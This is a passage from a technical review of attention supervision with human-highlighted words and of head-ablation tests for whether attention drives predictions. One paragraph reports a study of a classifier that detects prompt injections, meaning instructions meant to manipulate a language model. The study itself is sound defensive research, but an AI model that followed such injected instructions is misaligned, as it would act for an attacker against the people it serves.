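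The evidence also agreed fairly well with the coders' evidence. By the study's overlap measure, 74.5 per cent of it matched on at least one token, compared with 67.1 per cent without the short phrases. The record contained 98.9 per cent of the evidence word for word, and the exceptions included "Astha" for "Asthma".

Even when the model writes the evidence first, the code may not depend on it, because the model can still read the whole record when it chooses the code. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the code depends on the evidence, for example by replacing the written phrase and checking whether the code changed. Their results therefore support the plausibility of the evidence but not its faithfulness.

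### Codes with no marked evidence

The inpatient part of MDACE covers 918 of the roughly 14,000 codes in the older version of the coding system, so the attention loss has no target for most codes. Whether those codes still benefit from the loss depends on what they share with the covered codes.

In a model like CAML, code i has its own query uᵢ, while all codes share the vectors hₙ. The derivative of the divergence loss with respect to uᵢ is

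Σₙ (aₙ − tₙ) hₙ

so evidence for one code changes that code's query directly but leaves every other query alone. Other codes can benefit only through the shared parts of the network. If the network stopped storing information at punctuation marks, for example, attention might improve for all codes. But a rare disease's query would get no direct instruction to prefer the name of the disease to a drug that often appears with it. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Edin and colleagues report separate results for codes with and without marked evidence in the training data, so the size of any shared benefit is unknown.

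Rare codes are also hard to predict. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), PLM-ICD had an F1 of 65.6 per cent on common codes and 22.7 per cent on rare ones. The best system built on a large language model reached 56.0 per cent on rare codes, though PLM-ICD was the best on common ones. A classifier has to learn a query for each code from examples, while a language model may already have learned the names of rare diseases. But *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders* (2026) warns that language models can omit a rare code even when the record contains evidence for it.

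Zhang and colleagues' short phrases can supply evidence for rare codes without the need to find and annotate a whole record for each one. A language model wrote the phrases from the code's official description and from examples for neighbouring codes, which might differ only in the side of the body or the severity of the condition. A language model then checked whether each phrase sounded natural and supported the code, and human reviewers agreed with at least 96 per cent of its judgements in a sample. With the phrases, the coding model did substantially better on outpatient codes that appeared in none of its 248 full documents.

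Sometimes the record contains no evidence to mark. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model search discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, it found no support for 20.6 per cent of the assigned codes, partly because the hospital's coders had used notes missing from the public data. Training on such a code still rewards attention to any words that help predict it. The divergence loss cannot correct this because it has no target without marked words. Zhang and colleagues let the language model answer "No Evidence Found" and extracted no phrases for those codes.

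## Training attention on words that people highlighted

In medical coding, one record has many codes, and each code's attention map is trained to match the evidence for that code. In most collections of highlighted words, each text has a single correct label, and annotators highlight the words that justify it. Researchers then train one attention map, shared by all the labels, to match those words.

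The attention map therefore isn't specific to a class. If the model calls a post hateful, a reader can take the highlighted words as evidence of hate, but the reader would have to use the same map if the model called the post merely offensive. Training on highlighted words ties attention to classes more loosely than using a head per class does, but researchers have measured its effects much more fully.

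Many of those measurements use *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, recorded which community it targeted, and highlighted the words behind their decision. Mathew and colleagues found that even very accurate classifiers did not score highly on plausibility or faithfulness.

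### Human highlights, sparsity and a rule of thumb

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* compares three ways to make attention more plausible in a recurrent network with a single attention map. Each adds an attention loss, multiplied by a constant λ between 0 and 0.1, to the classification loss. The first loss is the entropy of the attention weights, and minimizing it makes attention sparser. The second compares attention with the human highlights, and the third compares it with a target produced by a rule of thumb. The paper uses HateXplain, restaurant reviews with highlighted words (YelpHat) and the sentence pairs of e-SNLI.

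For the human highlights, supervising the softmax weights directly did not work in practice. (Normalised weights cannot match a mask with several ones.) The researchers instead pass each attention score through a sigmoid, giving a value βᵢ, and compare these values with the mask m using the Jaccard overlap:

J = Σ βᵢmᵢ / (Σ βᵢ + Σ mᵢ − Σ βᵢmᵢ)

Suppose annotators marked the last two of three words and the sigmoid values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. J is then 1.5 / (1.7 + 2 − 1.5), or 0.68. The published formula uses J itself as the loss, but training would then lower J instead of raising it, so the loss should be 1 − J, or 0.32. An unmarked word with a value near zero barely changes J, so the many unmarked words in a long text don't dominate the loss. The network still combines the words using softmax weights. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so training also changes which words rank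 highest in the attention map.

Both the human highlights and the entropy penalty raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on all three datasets. The rule of thumb, which favours nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked on two of them and could beat the human highlights on restaurant reviews. It had little effect on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. For the two classification datasets, the rule also weights each word by how often annotators highlighted it, so it still needs some human annotation. The rule also limits how high the AUPRC can go, because the trained attention converged on the rule's own AUPRC, which was 0.655 for restaurant reviews and 0.522 for HateXplain.

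Classification performance mostly held up, and human highlights lowered it only on e-SNLI. The researchers attribute the drop to the annotation instructions, which led annotators not to highlight words that both sentences share. If one sentence describes a dog running in a field and the other a dog running, the shared words are the best evidence that the second follows from the first. Training attention away from them removes useful evidence from the summary that the classifier receives. At λ = 0.06, the entropy penalty also lowered the F-score on e-SNLI, from 0.815 to about 0.793, and the attention for one pair shrank to "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second.

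The number of recurrent layers mattered more than the choice of loss. With three or five layers instead of one, classification improved but attention became less plausible, whichever loss the researchers used. They suspected that deeper layers keep what the classifier needs and discard what would let attention tell words apart, so they doubted that the results would carry over to transformers, which have many layers. After preliminary experiments with models like BERT, they also had little hope of finding one head or layer with plausible attention.

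### Training one head in BERT

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a BERT head to be plausible rather than looking for one that already was. BERT adds a special position at the start of each text, and the classifier reads only that position's final vector. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) takes one head in the ninth of BERT's 12 layers and compares its attention weights from this position to every word against a label mask, which marks the words highlighted by at least half of the annotators who highlighted anything. SRA adds the mean squared difference, multiplied by α = 10, to the classification loss. Normal posts add nothing to this term.

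The table compares SRA with HateXplain's own baselines. IoU F1 and AUPRC measure plausibility, and the last two columns measure faithfulness (lower is better for sufficiency).

| Model | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, ordinary attention | 0.614 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent network, trained on highlights | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
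| BERT, ordinary attention | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with SRA | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

SRA's IoU F1 is four times that of ordinary BERT attention, but its AUPRC is slightly lower. The two scores can disagree because only IoU F1 depends on a cut-off. If a person marks two words and a model always highlights its top five, the overlap ratio can't exceed 0.4, which is too low to count as a match even when the model ranks those two words highest. Eilertsen and colleagues do not state SRA's cut-off. They also took the baseline scores from the earlier study but made their own random split of the posts. Much of the fourfold gain may therefore come from how they measured it.

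Their own runs with different values of α give a fairer comparison.

| α | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | Correlation between attention and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no supervision) | 0.671 | 0.019 | −0.084 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.397 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.537 | 0.624 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.572 | 0.649 |

The correlation is computed without a cut-off, so supervision clearly changed where this head attends. Macro F1 varied between 0.669 and 0.694 across the values of α tested, with no steady trend. The results were similar on 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments about politicians, where setting α = 10 raised the correlation from −0.385 to 0.725 and macro F1 went from 0.903 to 0.906. The doubts about transformers were too pessimistic in this respect, since a single BERT head can learn to produce plausible attention with no visible loss of accuracy.

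Eilertsen and colleagues also describe the explanations as more faithful, but this claim is harder to accept. Compared with ordinary BERT attention, sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness got slightly worse, and they give no faithfulness scores for their own unsupervised model. A negative sufficiency score means the model is more confident when it sees only the highlighted words, which is unsurprising if those words are insults. On the Portuguese comments, SRA's attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.454, while LIME reached 0.909 on an ordinary classifier of the same type. These figures come from differently trained models and different test samples, but they don't support the argument that SRA's attention reflects the model's decision better than methods applied after training.

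In two of their examples, a reader who saw only the attention map would probably have guessed the model's prediction wrong. One post compares refugees to rabid foxes, and its correct label is hate speech. SRA's head attended to the words that annotators had highlighted, but the model still predicted "offensive", giving it a probability of 0.60, against 0.39 for hate speech. The unsupervised model had given "offensive" 0.90 and hate speech 0.07, so supervision may have helped. Another post uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The head put 99 per cent of its weight on the slur, and the model correctly predicted "normal".

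### Almost any head can learn the highlights

Eilertsen and colleagues also supervised attention elsewhere in BERT. When they supervised the average of all the heads in a layer, each of the last six layers reached an IoU F1 between 0.523 and 0.541. When they supervised the 12 heads of the ninth layer one at a time, the scores were between 0.528 and 0.551. Macro F1 stayed between 0.665 and 0.687 in all these runs. Eilertsen and colleagues did not supervise single heads in other layers, so their claim that SRA works with all attention heads goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

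The paper presents these results as evidence of robustness, and a designer indeed doesn't have to search for the right head. But if nearly any head can learn to attend to the highlighted words, the loss is probably not strengthening a head that already found the evidence for the classifier. The word vectors in these layers seem to contain enough information to recognise the kind of word that people highlight, and any head can learn to use it. The other 143 heads have no such target, so they can keep supplying whatever the classifier used before. The results for α = 0.05 fit this account. This weak loss produced about two thirds of the largest gain in IoU F1 without changing macro F1, which suggests that nothing else in the model had depended on where the head attended.

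A trained head could still become important to the prediction. These experiments can't rule that out, because they measure how well each head learns its target but never disable a head after training.

### Effects on bias

Hate speech classifiers can give too much weight to words for identity groups, so studies of HateXplain also measure bias. The usual scores give the probability that a classifier ranks a toxic post above a normal one, calculated for each group and then combined. The scores differ in which of these posts mention the group.

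| Posts compared | BERT, ordinary | BERT, trained on highlights | SRA model, α = 0 | SRA model, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mention the group | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| Only the normal post does | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Only the toxic post does | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.819 |

Training on highlights improved all three scores for HateXplain's own baselines, shown in the first two columns. Mathew and colleagues therefore report that models trained on the highlights show less unintended bias towards the targeted communities.

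Eilertsen and colleagues credit SRA with a large improvement in the last row, because their main result of 0.835 is well above the earlier supervised BERT's 0.763. But their own model had already reached 0.817 without supervision. The matched comparison in the last two columns shows almost no effect on bias. It is unclear why the earlier method helped more, since the two methods differ in both the target and the heads they train.

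### When highlights help accuracy

Kamp and colleagues tested tasks beyond hate speech. They trained the last-layer attention of four transformers on six datasets, divided into 14 tasks, with three runs for each model and task. Average F1 rose in 27 of the 56 combinations, but the gain was consistent across resampled runs in only 10. Five of those 10 were with BERT, and none were with GPT-Neo, a small text-generating model.

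BERT's largest gain came in deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. F1 rose by 14 per cent, from 0.69 to 0.79, on topics missing from the training data, and by 1 per cent on familiar topics. Classifiers for this task tend to rely on the vocabulary of particular topics, so the highlights may have steered BERT towards words that are also useful on other topics. However, the other three models did worse on the new topics, by 3 to 7 per cent.

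Some large gains also start from a poor baseline. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, improved by 22 per cent on one version of HateXplain, from 0.50 to 0.61, but BERT scored 0.66 there without training on highlights.

Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, found more consistent gains on hate speech in Telugu, Hindi and English. They trained attention on highlighted words, then explained the classifiers with LIME, which does not use attention. Each cell gives two results for the multilingual transformer XLM-R, first with ordinary training and then with training on highlights.

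| Language | Accuracy | LIME's token F1 | LIME's comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.793, 0.846 | 0.514, 0.549 | 0.647, 0.740 |
| Hindi | 0.854, 0.859 | 0.307, 0.313 | 0.665, 0.701 |
| English | 0.822, 0.835 | 0.389, 0.467 | 0.650, 0.745 |

The accuracy gain was again largest where the ordinary model was weakest. A second transformer, MuRIL, specialises in Indian languages. It started at 0.860 on Telugu and gained only 1.4 points.

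The LIME columns are some of the best evidence that attention supervision can change what a model relies on. This may be because Rehman and colleagues compute attention from the similarity between each word's vector and the vector for the whole text, so training has to change those vectors. SRA trains only one head out of 144 and can leave the others unchanged. But Rehman and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs, and a rise in comprehensiveness may partly reflect a change in how the model reacts to missing words.

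### When highlights remove useful context

A person who highlights a phrase can expect others to read the rest of the text too, so a model that relied on the phrase alone would lose information. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) measured this effect by comparing supervision that changes only the top layer's attention with supervision that reaches the whole model.

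They trained a transformer on sentences from film reviews and also tested it on other collections of reviews. In one version, they minimised the sum of the classification loss and a loss on the top layer's attention. In a stricter version, they minimised the classification loss while keeping the attention loss below a fixed limit. They also tried the stricter version with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers.

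To see whether the model itself had changed, they used several measures that training had not targeted. One was DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers to the prediction. The two middle columns of the table show how well attention and DecompX rank highlighted words above other words. Random scores would get 50. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

| Training | Top-layer attention | DecompX | F1, film sentences | F1, full film reviews | F1, Amazon reviews |
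|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 84.1 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 81.4 |

Training the top layer's attention more than doubled the attention score but left the DecompX score unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the loss, because the model can satisfy it in the top layer while still using other words in the layers below. Average F1 on the full film reviews improved, largely because fewer runs generalised badly, and apparently not because the model relied more on the highlighted words.

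Strict training with rollout did increase that reliance, and F1 then fell on all five test collections. SRA and similar methods may therefore preserve accuracy partly because they don't change the model much. The e-SNLI results fit this explanation. With highlights that leave out shared words, Kamp and colleagues found small but consistent losses for ModernBERT and GPT-Neo and no clear change for the other two models.

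### Whether sufficient highlights help more

Highlights cost money to collect, so it is useful to predict whether training on them will help. Kamp and colleagues tested whether the sufficiency of human highlights predicts this. They measured sufficiency by how much the correct label's probability falls when an ordinary model sees only the highlighted words. Training on the highlights might be expected to help more when the fall is smaller.

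The sufficiency score did not reliably predict how much training attention on highlighted words would help. For BERT, the correlation between the two was −0.49, which is in the expected direction but rests on six datasets and could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none.

For individual texts, the pattern was reversed. Models usually classified texts with the highest scores, where the context added most, more accurately than texts with the lowest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the context more than the strength of the highlighted words. But some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A score above 0.5 is possible only if the correct label has a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and in a two-class task the prediction is then correct. For the same reason, a score below −0.5 means that the prediction is wrong.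 The thresholds they observed for BERT on the argument task, at about 0.5 and −0.5, match these limits.

They also computed the scores for BERT and Pythia, another text-generating model, after training on the highlights. The scores moved further from zero, became more variable, or both. If training had made the models rely on the highlighted words, the scores should have moved closer to zero, because those words alone would have come closer to reproducing the full-text prediction.

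### Annotators who highlight different words

Training a single attention map requires a single target, but people often disagree about which words matter. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that agreement on HateXplain, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.49 for highlights and 0.42 for labels. On the Portuguese comments, it is 0.62 for highlights and 0.75 for labels.

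How the annotators' highlights are combined changes what the head learns. SRA uses a majority vote. HateXplain's own method averages the three annotators' masks and applies a softmax. In a three-word example where no annotator highlighted the first word, two highlighted the second and all three highlighted the third, the averages are 0, 0.67 and 1, and the softmax turns them into 0.18, 0.34 and 0.48. The word that nobody highlighted still gets some of the target weight, although the method includes a temperature setting that can sharpen the result.

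Kamp and colleagues compared masks of words that at least one annotator had highlighted with masks of words that every annotator had highlighted. The F1 scores do not support their conclusion that the broader masks are better, which they based on relative gains that were mostly larger. Each cell shows ordinary training first, then training on highlights.

| Model | Highlighted by any annotator | Highlighted by all annotators |
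|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Pythia | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 0.50, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.54, 0.55 |

Ordinary training never uses the masks, so the first number in each cell should differ between columns only by chance. It was lower in the "any annotator" column for Pythia and ModernBERT, which made their relative gains there look larger. When trained on highlights, models did as well or slightly better with the narrower masks.

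Muscato and colleagues retrained SRA on several kinds of target. The "graded" target gives each word a value based on how many annotators chose it, and the model trained on this target also learned from the spread of the annotators' labels. These are the results on HateXplain.

| Target | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 |
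| Any annotator | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.428 |
| Random words | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.380 |
| Graded | 0.673 | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.406 |

Surprisingly, training on random words gave the highest IoU F1. Muscato and colleagues do not say where they sampled these words from. Perhaps they sampled from words that at least one annotator had highlighted, since words drawn from the whole post would give the head no pattern to learn. The differences between the scores are also uncertain, because the majority-vote scores match the original SRA paper's five-run averages to three decimal places, while the other scores come from a single random seed.

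They conclude that the metrics generally favour softer targets. That is true of AUPRC in this table, but not of the Portuguese comments, where annotators agree more. On those comments, the majority vote had an IoU F1 of 0.716, against 0.429 for a graded target and 0.321 for words that any annotator chose. The majority vote also scored best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Annotators sometimes highlight different words because they chose different labels. In one HateXplain post about immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and highlighted terms for the targeted group and its politics. The third chose "offensive" and also highlighted "idiot". SRA's majority vote combines all three masks, so the target can mix evidence for two classes. Separate heads for "hate speech" and "offensive" could preserve the distinction by learning only from the annotators who chose each label, but none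 of these studies tried this.

Some researchers treat disagreement as error. Rehman and colleagues gave their annotators further guidance and had them highlight the texts again. Agreement was between 61 and 80 per cent before this and reached a kappa above 0.8 afterwards. Eilertsen and colleagues had two researchers review 597 test posts that SRA had misclassified and removed 335 whose labels looked doubtful. Macro F1 then rose from 0.682 to 0.796, but removing only misclassified posts was bound to raise it.

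People also disagree when they rate the finished explanations. Muscato and colleagues showed 40 HateXplain posts to five people, who rated the plausibility and faithfulness of the model's highlights from 1 to 5, and agreement was low overall. In one case with higher agreement, four of the five gave the top score for faithfulness even though the highlights included "if", "do" and "who". The raters couldn't see what the model used, so the score probably reflects how convincing they found the explanation.

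### A separate explainer

Producing human-like highlights doesn't require changing the classifier. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) keeps a trained BERT fixed and trains a small second network, ExpNet, on BERT's attention weights. For each word, ExpNet receives the weights between the word and the special position, in both directions, from each of the last layer's 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into the probability that a person would highlight the word.

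Mihaila tested ExpNet on each of three tasks after training it on the other two: detecting hate speech, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and spotting ungrammatical sentences. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supplied the training highlights for the last two tasks, and people annotated all the test sets. ExpNet's F1 for identifying highlighted words was 0.473 on hate speech (HateXplain), 0.398 on film reviews and 0.468 on grammar, compared with 0.396, 0.350 and 0.356 for the best established methods.

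The cut-off also affects this comparison. ExpNet determines how many words to highlight, while the other methods highlight a fixed number for each task. On the grammar task, random highlighting scored 0.387, better than every established method. When Mihaila compared only how the methods ranked words, ExpNet came first on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

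ExpNet leaves BERT unchanged, so it cannot affect BERT's accuracy or the evidence BERT relies on. This avoids the drawbacks of training on highlights, but ExpNet also cannot make BERT use better evidence. ExpNet learns which attention patterns go with the words that people highlight, but Mihaila did not test whether BERT's predictions depend on those words.

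## Testing whether a supervised head drives the prediction

Attention supervision can make a head attend to the words people highlight, but this does not show that the prediction depends on the head. Researchers had already debated whether predictions depend on attention in ordinary models, which are trained only on the final labels.

### The dispute over ordinary attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both ideas, mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention map.

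Attention agreed only modestly with gradients. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged about 0.39 on short film reviews (SST), 0.37 on long ones (IMDb) and only 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processes each word without its context, it was between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same texts. Tau gives the order of the unimportant words as much influence as the order of the important ones, which may lower it. But gradients and the effect of leaving out one word at a time generally agreed much better with each other than attention did with either.

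"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether a trained network's predictions depend on its attention weights by changing only those weights and keeping the word vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the attention highlighted "waste". Different weights highlighted "was" instead, but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. The paper then searched, for each text, for the most different weights that would move the output by no more than 0.01, and often found weights almost as different as possible. Hospital records were a partial exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words nearly settle the diagnosis.

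In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard, testing only whether the weights show which of the attention layer's inputs matter, regardless of how earlier layers had changed the words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the predicted class for only 9 to 14 per cent of texts.

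They also removed inputs one at a time, ranked by attention or by gradients, until the decision changed. In every network that mixed context into its word or sentence vectors, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the layers below the attention.

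### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 weights and the classifier outputs one number, so many combinations of weights will give the same output. However, no single trained model had produced all of them.

They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, because, as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Keeping the attention weights equal throughout training lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records.

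Next they trained an adversary, a complete model with the loss

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the ordinary model. TVD measures the difference between their predictions and KL the difference between their attention weights, so the adversary learns to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, though the weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On IMDb, the adversary's attention was well over half the maximum distance from the original, and its F1 was 0.906, against 0.902 for the ordinary model.

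Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
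| Ordinary attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary model's weights were useful and the adversary's mostly weren't, so ordinary attention is not arbitrary. This is evidence that the highly weighted words are informative, but not that the original model relied on them, since words highlighted by people would probably also do well in this test. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that the adversaries should make people cautious about looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights.

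### What supervision answers

Attention supervision addresses the complaint that the weights are arbitrary. If many sets of weights predict equally well, supervising attention with a label mask steers training toward one of them, and toward the same one in every run. Jain and Wallace described tying attention to human rationales as potentially promising, and one of the two had earlier presented supervised attention as a way to make models interpretable.

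Supervising attention does not answer the objection that the prediction hardly depends on the attention weights. It resembles the adversary's training, since both combine a term that preserves good predictions with a term that moves the attention. The adversary's term moves it away from an ordinary model's weights, while supervision moves it towards a mask. Adversarial training can move attention a long way while the predictions stay almost the same. The same may be true of supervision when a model has convincing attention and unchanged accuracy.

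Whether a supervised head drives the prediction may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training the adversary failed to produce different attention for question answering or sentence pairs, so predictions on those tasks may be tied more closely to the weights. Supervising the weights also does not stop earlier layers from mixing each word with its context.

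### A head that matches its labels and hardly matters

Suppose a model computes the score for the negative class as

z = 0.1h + 0.9p

where h is the output of the supervised head and p comes from another path, such as the other heads or a residual connection. The text is "a total rehash", and the head's values for the three words are 0, 4 and 4. The head puts half its weight on "total" and half on "rehash", exactly as the labels require, so h is 4. The other path also responds to these two words, and p is 4. The score for the positive class is always 0, and a softmax over the two scores gives the probabilities.

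| Change to the model or text | h | p | Negative score | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Equal attention weights in the head | 2.67 | 4 | 3.87 | 0.980 |
| Head removed | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.973 |
| Other path removed | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| "total" and "rehash" deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The head agrees perfectly with the labels, but removing it lowers the probability by less than one point. Deleting the words it attends to lowers the probability by 48 points, because the other path loses them too. The attention map would therefore score well on comprehensiveness even though the head contributes almost nothing to the prediction. In a text where the other path responded to different words, the same map would not show which words drove the prediction.

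Training can easily produce such a model. The attention loss depends on the head's attention weights but not on the numbers 0.1 and 0.9, so minimizing it does not increase the head's share. Minimizing the classification loss would increase that share only if the head supplied information that the other path lacked. Any effect of the head's attention on the classification loss is multiplied by 0.1, so moving the attention to the labelled words barely reduces accuracy.

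Multiplying a head's output by 0.1 reduces its effect on the prediction, but a later layer can do the same by giving that output little weight. The coefficient alone is weak evidence of how much the head matters, because a head with a coefficient of 0.1 and outputs ten times as large has the same effect as one with a coefficient of 1. Measuring how much the prediction depends on the head requires changing the model or its input.

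### Removing one head at a time

The most direct test is ablation, which means removing each head in turn and recording the change in every class score. The numbers below are invented and show the average fall in each column's class score on texts of that class.

| Head removed | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

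The negative and neutral heads mainly affect their own classes, but removing the positive head lowers the negative score more than the positive score. Calling it the positive head would therefore be misleading, even if its attention matched the labels well. If the class probabilities come from a softmax, the test should also compare the class scores within each text, because lowering them all by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

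The test is uninformative in a model like CAML because each code's logit depends only on its own attention map. Removing the map always removes all the evidence for that code and does not affect the other codes. The test is more useful for MHAL, whose sentence classifier can use every head, and for SRA, which supervises one of BERT's 144 heads.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, report results by class for a classifier whose heads were not supervised with class labels. The classifier detects prompt injections, which are instructions meant to manipulate a language model. For each class, the researchers removed the six heads that seemed to most influence correct predictions of that class, then counted the change in correct answers on 30,000 prompts, a third of which were attacks.

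| Heads chosen for | Correct answers lost on attacks | Correct answers lost on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 257 | −50 (a gain) |
| Harmless prompts | 138 | 9 |

The heads chosen for harmless prompts mattered far more for detecting attacks. Among correctly classified harmless prompts, one head in the last layer had the strongest average influence towards both classes, pushing towards one or the other depending on the prompt. A two-class classifier is a difficult case, though, because anything that pushes a prompt towards one class pushes it away from the other. The comparison also didn't test removing randomly chosen heads, so removing any six heads may have caused some of the same losses.

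### Getting the ablation right

It is easy to remove a head incorrectly. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that set part of an attention layer's output to zero after the layer had mixed its heads, which removes part of every head instead of one whole head. On the language model GPT-2 small, this method's results were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (correlation 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

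Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got no answers right on simple arithmetic, so its accuracy there could not fall. It got 99.5 per cent right on a word-copying task, but the probability it gave to a correct answer could fall a long way without changing that answer. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer.

Huang chose the five most important heads for copying on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The heads clearly mattered, but it was less clear that their effect was specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, and about 8 per cent of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a larger rerun, this rose to 27 per cent. The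 selected heads did pass this test on a smaller model, DistilGPT2.

A class-specific head would have to pass the same kind of test by affecting its own class more than the others, and by a wider margin than random heads do. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also removes every head in the same layers, which gives a useful upper limit on the damage. If removing a few chosen heads causes nearly as much damage as removing all of them, the effect is probably not just due to their layers.

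### When other heads compensate

A head can also matter more than its removal suggests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads help it choose the right name, whose logit exceeds the other's by 2.57. Removing the three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

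To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure how much each remaining head matters before and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by the increase. Known backups ranked above other heads 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. A researcher could test a supervised head by removing it, looking for heads that become more important, and then removing those heads along with it.

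Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They varied the strength of an important signal gradually instead of deleting it, in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. These components were already counteracting the signal at full strength and did so less as it weakened, rather than switching on when it disappeared. In the GPT-2 circuit for choosing names, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way.

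If Ahmad and colleagues are right, other components may already cancel part of a supervised head's output in the intact model. On either account, removing one head may have little effect even if that head contributes to the prediction.

Setting a head's output to zero also puts the network in a state that may never have occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts is less drastic. If a head has several unrelated functions, as Kadem and Zheng point out, removing it disrupts all of them, so a large effect doesn't show that the head's class evidence was responsible.

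### Changing the weights or removing the words

A gentler test keeps the head's values but replaces its attention weights. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives the formula for uniform weights in a language model where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Every weight in row i, counting from zero, becomes 1/(i + 1), and the other heads stay unchanged. For a classifier that attends to all n words, each weight would be 1/n. Shuffling the original weights instead preserves how concentrated they are.

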